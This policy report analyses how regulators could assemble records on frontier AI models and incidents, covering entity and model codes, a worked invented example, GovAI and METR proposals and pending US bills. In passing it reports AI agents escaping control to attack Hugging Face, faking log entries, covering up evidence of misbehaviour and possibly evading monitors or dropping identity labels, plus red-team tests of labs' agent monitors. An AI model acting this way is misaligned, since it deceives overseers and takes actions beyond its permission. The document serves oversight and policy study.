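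A regulator can have every contract on file and still get the total wrong. In an invented example, a fund called Northgate has sold $7 billion of protection in two contracts. Both parties to the second contract have reported it, so the regulator could count it twice.

| Repository | Seller's name in the record | Buyer | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Northgate Capital LLC | Bank A | $4 billion |
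| Second | Northgate Cap. | Bank B | $3 billion |
| Third | NGC Fund | Bank B | $3 billion |

An official who searches for "Northgate Capital LLC" finds $4 billion. One who recognises all three names and adds up the amounts gets $10 billion, which is too high because the contract with Bank B appears twice. To find the correct figure, the official needs one code that identifies the firm and another that identifies the trade.

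The firm's code is the legal entity identifier, a 20-character string that regulators began to introduce in 2012. Its public register can also show a firm's parent company. International guidance on common codes for trades and types of product followed in 2017, and the CFTC has required the product code only since January 2024. Regulators can use the codes to match records, but not to correct a wrong amount or find a contract that nobody reported.

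Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that broad or vague reporting duties for AI could produce large amounts of inconsistent data. They propose that reporting at first be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest. Swap reporting suggests that vagueness does more damage than breadth. The duty to report swaps was very broad, but firms knew what a swap was, and the worst problems came from how they described their swaps.

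Company identification codes would be easy to apply to AI. If a developer rented chips through two subsidiaries, a shared register of parent companies could let an official connect the two accounts, provided the ownership records were correct. The codes work as well for five firms as for five thousand, and company names don't need to be hidden.

Assigning a shared code to an incident is harder than assigning one to a swap, because the two parties to a swap know each other and can agree on a code when they sign. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so it could not have put OpenAI's incident number on its own report until somebody had matched the two companies' accounts of the attack.

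Models also lack the fixed terms of a contract. The parties to a swap record any amendment, but internal models change almost continuously, so a regulator would have to decide how much change makes a new model. If the threshold were too low, one system could have hundreds of codes in a year, while too high a threshold would give very different versions the same code.

### How far the comparisons hold

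Ortega (2025) argues in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research are promising templates for AI, because the worst accidents in all of these fields could kill thousands of people. This is a good argument for taking AI incidents as seriously as plane crashes, but it doesn't show that the same rules would work for AI. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) succeeds because pilots survive and report many small mistakes, which has little to do with how many people the worst crash could kill.

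Ansari is more doubtful and finds only partial lessons in aviation, drug surveillance and the monitoring of financial transactions. Ansari considers aviation the most useful of the three for incident reporting, particularly its separation of airlines, regulators and investigators. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

The Washington collision supports this view. The FAA ran the air traffic system, held much of the data and missed the danger. The NTSB had no part in running the system and could examine the FAA, the Army and the airline together and publish criticism of each. Even so, the FAA did not give the NTSB every document it requested. Frontier AI has no equivalent body. After the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked by invitation, and OpenAI chose which weeks they could examine.

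## How could a regulator assemble a complete picture?

A regulator could collect safety records in one place, exchange them with other agencies, or leave them with the companies and inspect them there. Each approach has weaknesses that the others partly offset. The most promising arrangement is probably a small central register of models, training runs and incidents, combined with a legal right to inspect the detailed records at the companies.

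### What the regulator needs to know

| Question | Records that help answer it | Main gap in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which frontier models exist, including unreleased ones? | Developers' notices of training runs and internal models; providers' compute-use records, as a check | No law requires a list of internal models |
| What can they do? | Evaluation results before and after safeguards, with the test settings | Officials mostly see what developers agree to share |
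| Where do they run? | Compute-use records; developers' lists of products and internal uses | Reports on chips do not name the models |
| How have they failed? | Incident and near-miss reports; activity logs; victims' system logs | Developers and victims report to different offices, if they report at all |
| Did the fixes work? | The same evaluation before and after a fix; tests of the monitoring; later incident rates | No agency routinely collects these |

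The hardest question to answer is whether a fix has worked. If reported escapes fall after a developer installs a new monitor, the monitor may be stopping agents, or the agents may have found ways around it. To find out, somebody has to attack the monitor. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system. Both found new vulnerabilities that a count of incidents could not have revealed.

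### Three ways to organise the records

In a central design, developers, cloud providers and victims all report to one agency. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress came close to this by proposing an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal was narrower, but would also have given one agency training plans, details of large computing clusters, safety test results and security measures. METR (2024) supported the proposal in a formal comment because it would give the government "critical visibility" while affecting few organisations. An official could check training plans against computing cluster details without asking anyone's permission.

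Alternatively, existing agencies could keep their current roles and exchange reports using common definitions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants the White House budget office to lead a group of agencies that would decide what counts as an incident, what a report contains and how to follow it up. The group would also create a shared data format and a submission portal. In Britain, where the government has preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has urged the science ministry to introduce incident reporting so that central teams can coordinate responses and draw lessons across sectors.

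With a common reporting form, secrecy rules would still stop some agencies from sharing what they have, and someone would still have to notice when two agencies hold reports about the same event.

In the remaining design, the holders keep their records, and the regulator either sends them questions, as the FDA does through Sentinel, or sends inspectors. Anthropic likens METR's place inside the company to bank supervision, in which examiners work full time inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison slightly overstates METR's position, because bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

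Legislators can also question developers. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He could ask about the attack only because it was already public.

Inspection also depends on the records being intact. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Each company could partly protect its logs, at little expense, by sending the regulator a daily digital fingerprint of them. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The regulator could not read the logs from the code, but an inspector could later use it to check whether they had been altered since that day.

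| | Central body | Exchange between agencies | Records stay with holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | High for the records that the law names | Depends on every agency being able and willing to share | Deep for one company at a time, but misses companies that nobody thinks to ask |
| Damage from a breach | Greatest, since one theft could expose several companies | Moderate: smaller stores, but more copies | Smallest at the regulator, though the companies remain targets |
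| Cost | High at the start, then one form for each company | Low at the start, then constant matching of reports | High for each inspection, with little to store |
| Political feasibility | Hardest, because existing agencies lose powers | Easiest, because they keep them | Voluntary versions exist, but a right of entry needs a law |

If officials had a summary of each training run and incident in one place, each perhaps a page long, they would know which detailed records to ask for. Copying all the records into a central store would add little. OpenAI was still working through more than seven billion log entries a month after the Hugging Face attack, and officials would never read most of them.

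### An example with five records

The companies and figures in this example are invented. A developer called Halden AI trains a model, and an outside evaluator tests it. Later, an AI agent breaks into the computers of Marlow Freight. Five records describe these events, and each goes to a different office or stays with the company that made it.

| Record | Name in the record | Contents |
|---|---|---|
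| Developer's training notice | Halden AI | One run from 1 February to 17 March, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Provider A's bill | Halden AI | 32,000 chips, 1 February to 17 March |
| Provider B's bill | HR Compute Ltd | 40,000 chips, 1 April to 15 May |
| Evaluation report, 28 March | "Kestrel" | The model solved 4 of 40 hacking tasks with its safeguards off |
| Victim's incident report, 3 June | Unknown AI agent | An agent broke into three of Marlow's servers |

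None of these records looks alarming for Halden. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it, provider A's chips performed 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 45 days, which matches the notice. Provider B's customer appears to be a different company. The model the evaluator tested was poor at hacking, and Marlow does not know whose agent attacked it.

Suppose the law requires anyone who rents more than 10,000 chips to supply a run code, which the provider puts on the bill. The developer also registers a code for each version of each model. Evaluators include this model code in their reports, and agents attach it to the requests they send to other organisations' systems.

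| Record | Run code | Model code |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training notice | R-118 | M-52, version 1 |
| Provider A's bill | R-118 | None |
| Provider B's bill | R-118 | None |
| Evaluation report | None | M-52, version 1 |
| Victim's incident report | None | M-52, version 2 |

Both bills now belong to the same run. On the same assumptions, provider B's chips performed

40,000 × 3,888,000 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

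The total is about 1.1 × 10^26, more than twice what Halden declared and above California's threshold. (If the chips achieved only 35% of their peak, the total would be just under the threshold but still almost twice the declared figure.)

The notice gives 17 March as the end of the run, but more of the computing under Halden's run code took place after that date than before it. The evaluator had finished testing version 1 by then, while the agent at Marlow carried the code for version 2. The reassuring test therefore provides little evidence about the model that apparently broke into Marlow, and nobody had told the regulator that version 2 existed.

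The joined records leave many questions unanswered. Provider B's bill does not prove that its chips trained version 2, because Halden might have used them to run version 1. Nobody has tested whether version 2 is better at hacking. The records also do not show what the agent's instructions were, or whether Halden hid the second rental or just forgot to update a form. The model code could be false, since another company's agent could copy it. A cryptographic signature would make copying much harder, but an agent that had escaped its developer's control might send its requests without one.

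The regulator would still know to ask Halden for its training records from April and May and the agent's logs from 3 June, and to have the evaluator run the same 40 tasks on version 2. If Halden had given provider B a made-up run code, the provider's report would contain a code that the register had never issued. If Halden had used its own chips, there would be no second bill, and the regulator would have to rely on inspections or electricity records.

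### GovAI's seven recommendations

The model code in the example depends on agents identifying themselves reliably. Zaheed Kara proposed this in September 2026 as one of seven changes to reporting rules. His GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, argues that the present rules do not reliably bring incidents to light. The public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, the breached organisations and government testers. The EU rules don't require developers to accept an outside investigation or to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

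The events of 2026 and the record of other industries give each recommendation some support.

| GovAI's recommendation | Evidence in favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face | A small office could receive too many reports |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | One of the two models in the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release | Officials may not know that a model exists |
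| Require independent investigations of serious cases | METR and Redwood Research reached a different view of the agents' motive from OpenAI's first account | Few people can do the work |
| Make agents easier to attribute | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it | An escaped agent may drop or fake its label |
| Specify which data developers must keep | At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked | Logs may contain secrets and personal data |
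| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Pilots report mistakes to NASA in return for limited protection | Protection could shield a reckless company |
| Require plans for fixes, check them and share the lessons | Controllers had proposed moving a helicopter route years before the Washington collision | The regulator needs the power to insist |

The rules on internal models and on keeping data matter most, because an investigator can do little with an incident that falls outside the law or left no logs. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a "post-deployment" regime for mandatory reporting, which could leave out a prototype that stays in the laboratory.

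The evidence is weakest for safe harbours, because NASA's protection covers penalties for individual pilots rather than lawsuits against companies. GovAI is therefore right to ask only for a trial scheme.

The industry would object most to combining so many purposes in one system. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them are different tasks, and that a mechanism built for all of them may be too broad to act on. This is a good reason to keep the forms and deadlines separate, but the records could still be linked by putting the same incident code on a warning to other developers, a report to the regulator and a victim's request for help.

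### METR's proposals on disclosure and investigation

GovAI's recommendations mostly concern what happens after something goes wrong. METR also wants developers to disclose more beforehand, and in June 2025 it set out what they should share about the risks of their models. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, developers would share more about their training processes and what their internal models can do, including unreleased ones. They could share some of this only with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

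METR acknowledges that such a duty could leak competitive information and discourage developers from looking for risks. Limiting who receives the information would help only with the leaks.

The idea has grown into a programme of regular assessments. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the aim of assessing the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry, and the four-company review in early 2026 was a first attempt. METR's comment on the White House's AI Action Plan also advised the US government to prepare for mandatory reports. It suggested considering them for training runs and deployments above a certain scale, if circumstances warranted it, and measuring how far AI had automated the leading developers' research.

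The best evidence for disclosure about internal models is METR's study of Anthropic's research pace, which relied on three models the public had not known about. But Anthropic agreed to the study, so it does not show what a reluctant company would reveal if the law required it.

METR's proposal for investigating incidents came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they might have done something worse in other conditions. They would then look for the cause by asking whether a particular stage of training rewarded the behaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's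 planned fix would remove the cause or only the symptom.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. If a model trained without a set of hacking exercises no longer broke out of its test environment, those exercises would be a likely cause.

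The investigation at OpenAI began the next day and fell well short of this standard. METR and Redwood Research did not have access to the main model, so they could describe what the agents were trying to do but could not explain how training had produced that behavior. No one has yet published an independent explanation.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and ablation tests could require repeating expensive training, so it would be unreasonable to demand one for every incident. METR suggests narrower initial inquiries that could establish the basic facts sooner, and a regulator could reserve full investigations for the worst cases.

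### Bills in Congress and the states

Three bills introduced in summer 2026 would each give federal officials part of what they lack. The table draws on the texts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), and on Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

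| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Secure AI Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Secretary of Commerce | NIST for incidents; the NSA for models |
| Incident reports | Mandatory, normally within 72 hours | Mandatory, within seven days | Voluntary |
| Models before release | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Reports of dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models | NSA access at least 21 days before release |
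| Sharing and matching | State attorneys general may choose to receive the reports | Commerce may share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies | One identifier for all reports of the same incident |

The FRONTIER Act uses much of the language of California's SB 53 but drops its most restrictive conditions. Developers would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term.

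The bill would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation and let it see unredacted records. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The organisation would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. This would be an improvement on METR's industry review, in which the companies saw the draft first and decided which of their secrets METR could publish.

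Even if Congress passed all three bills, the picture would be incomplete. The FRONTIER Act's register would list large developers, including every name under which they do business. That might help an official connect Halden AI with HR Compute, but the register would not list their models. The Senate bill has a register of models, but only of those available to the public. It also has the shared incident code, but the reports that carry it would be voluntary. None of the three bills' reporting rules would require cloud providers to submit their records, so officials would have no independent way to check a developer's account of its training runs.

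The FRONTIER Act would also override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. One set of rules would spare developers from filing several reports on the same incident. However, if the federal office turned out to be weak, states could no longer fill the gap with their own reporting laws. The bill also lacks the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft, according to a forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*. Employees could report to the Under Secretary through the public channel, but the bill would not protect their jobs.

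LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package might reach a floor vote in December. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates the AI Incident Reporting Act to 25 June. Any of these bills not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

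The next Congress may be keener to act, but jurisdiction over AI is divided among its committees. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. If Congress cannot put AI under a single committee, it will probably struggle to give one agency responsibility for the records.

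Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, because the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. A state could amend its law to require model codes or cover near misses, much as OpenAI has asked California to widen SB 53. But the FRONTIER Act could cancel such changes.

### Objections to a central record

The most obvious danger is theft. Even METR, a small nonprofit, had two security incidents in 2026, and a government store covering every frontier developer would attract far more skilled attackers. Stolen model weights would let a thief copy a model, while a list of run codes, dates and chip numbers would only help a competitor guess a company's plans. The Secure AI Development Act would make developers give the NSA access to their weights before release, which creates more risk than any of the bills' incident reports. Officials could avoid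 much of that risk by testing the models on the developers' own machines.

Agencies may also lack people who can understand the data they receive, and government salaries will not make hiring them easier. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the nonprofit struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

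The routine paperwork would be manageable, though. If all nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index each filed four risk summaries and two verification reports a year, officials would have 54 documents to read, about one a week. Incident reports could be far more numerous. If they used fixed fields and shared codes, software could group them by model or type of failure, and specialists could concentrate on the groups that looked serious. AI models could help read the attachments, but people would have to check their conclusions, as the Hugging Face investigation showed.

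The regulator would also have to pay those specialists, and the FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only the cost of registration. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a kind of bond, refunded in stages if they take part in good faith. That would encourage honest reporting, but it could not fund a permanent staff because the money would go back to the developers.

Companies may also capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. They are already helping to write the rules. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A leaked draft bill from Anthropic, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, would have displaced so much state law that thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not consider it clearly better than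 passing nothing.

Private inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Excluding all such people would leave very few who understand the models.

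The FRONTIER Act tries to limit these conflicts. Verification organisations would have to disclose their funding and show their independence from the industry, and a congressional watchdog would report on them every year. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes their licences, so a president friendly to the industry could weaken the whole system with one appointment. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) warns against creating an apparatus that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

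Several independent bodies with access to the same records would be a better safeguard than one honest regulator. State attorneys general could receive the incident reports, as the FRONTIER Act allows, and a separate investigator modelled on the NTSB could examine the regulator's own mistakes. Companies should also have to justify what they withhold. Evaluators currently have to justify in advance everything they want to publish, according to the forum post *Total research transparency would be nice*.

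The hardest objection to answer is that a national register would miss some models, such as those that foreign developers train and use entirely abroad. It could list a downloadable model but not the thousands of people who run copies on their own machines.

Regulators could still learn something about these models. They can test a downloadable model without asking anyone, and more thoroughly than most closed ones, because they have the weights. The EU's rules cover foreign developers that offer their models there. Victims can also report an attack no matter who made the agent, although CSET found only two organisations actively collecting reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. If somebody abroad removed the identifying code from a downloadable model and used it to attack Marlow Freight, the regulator could find out what the model was capable of and what it had done to Marlow,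 but probably not who was running it or how many other companies they had attacked.
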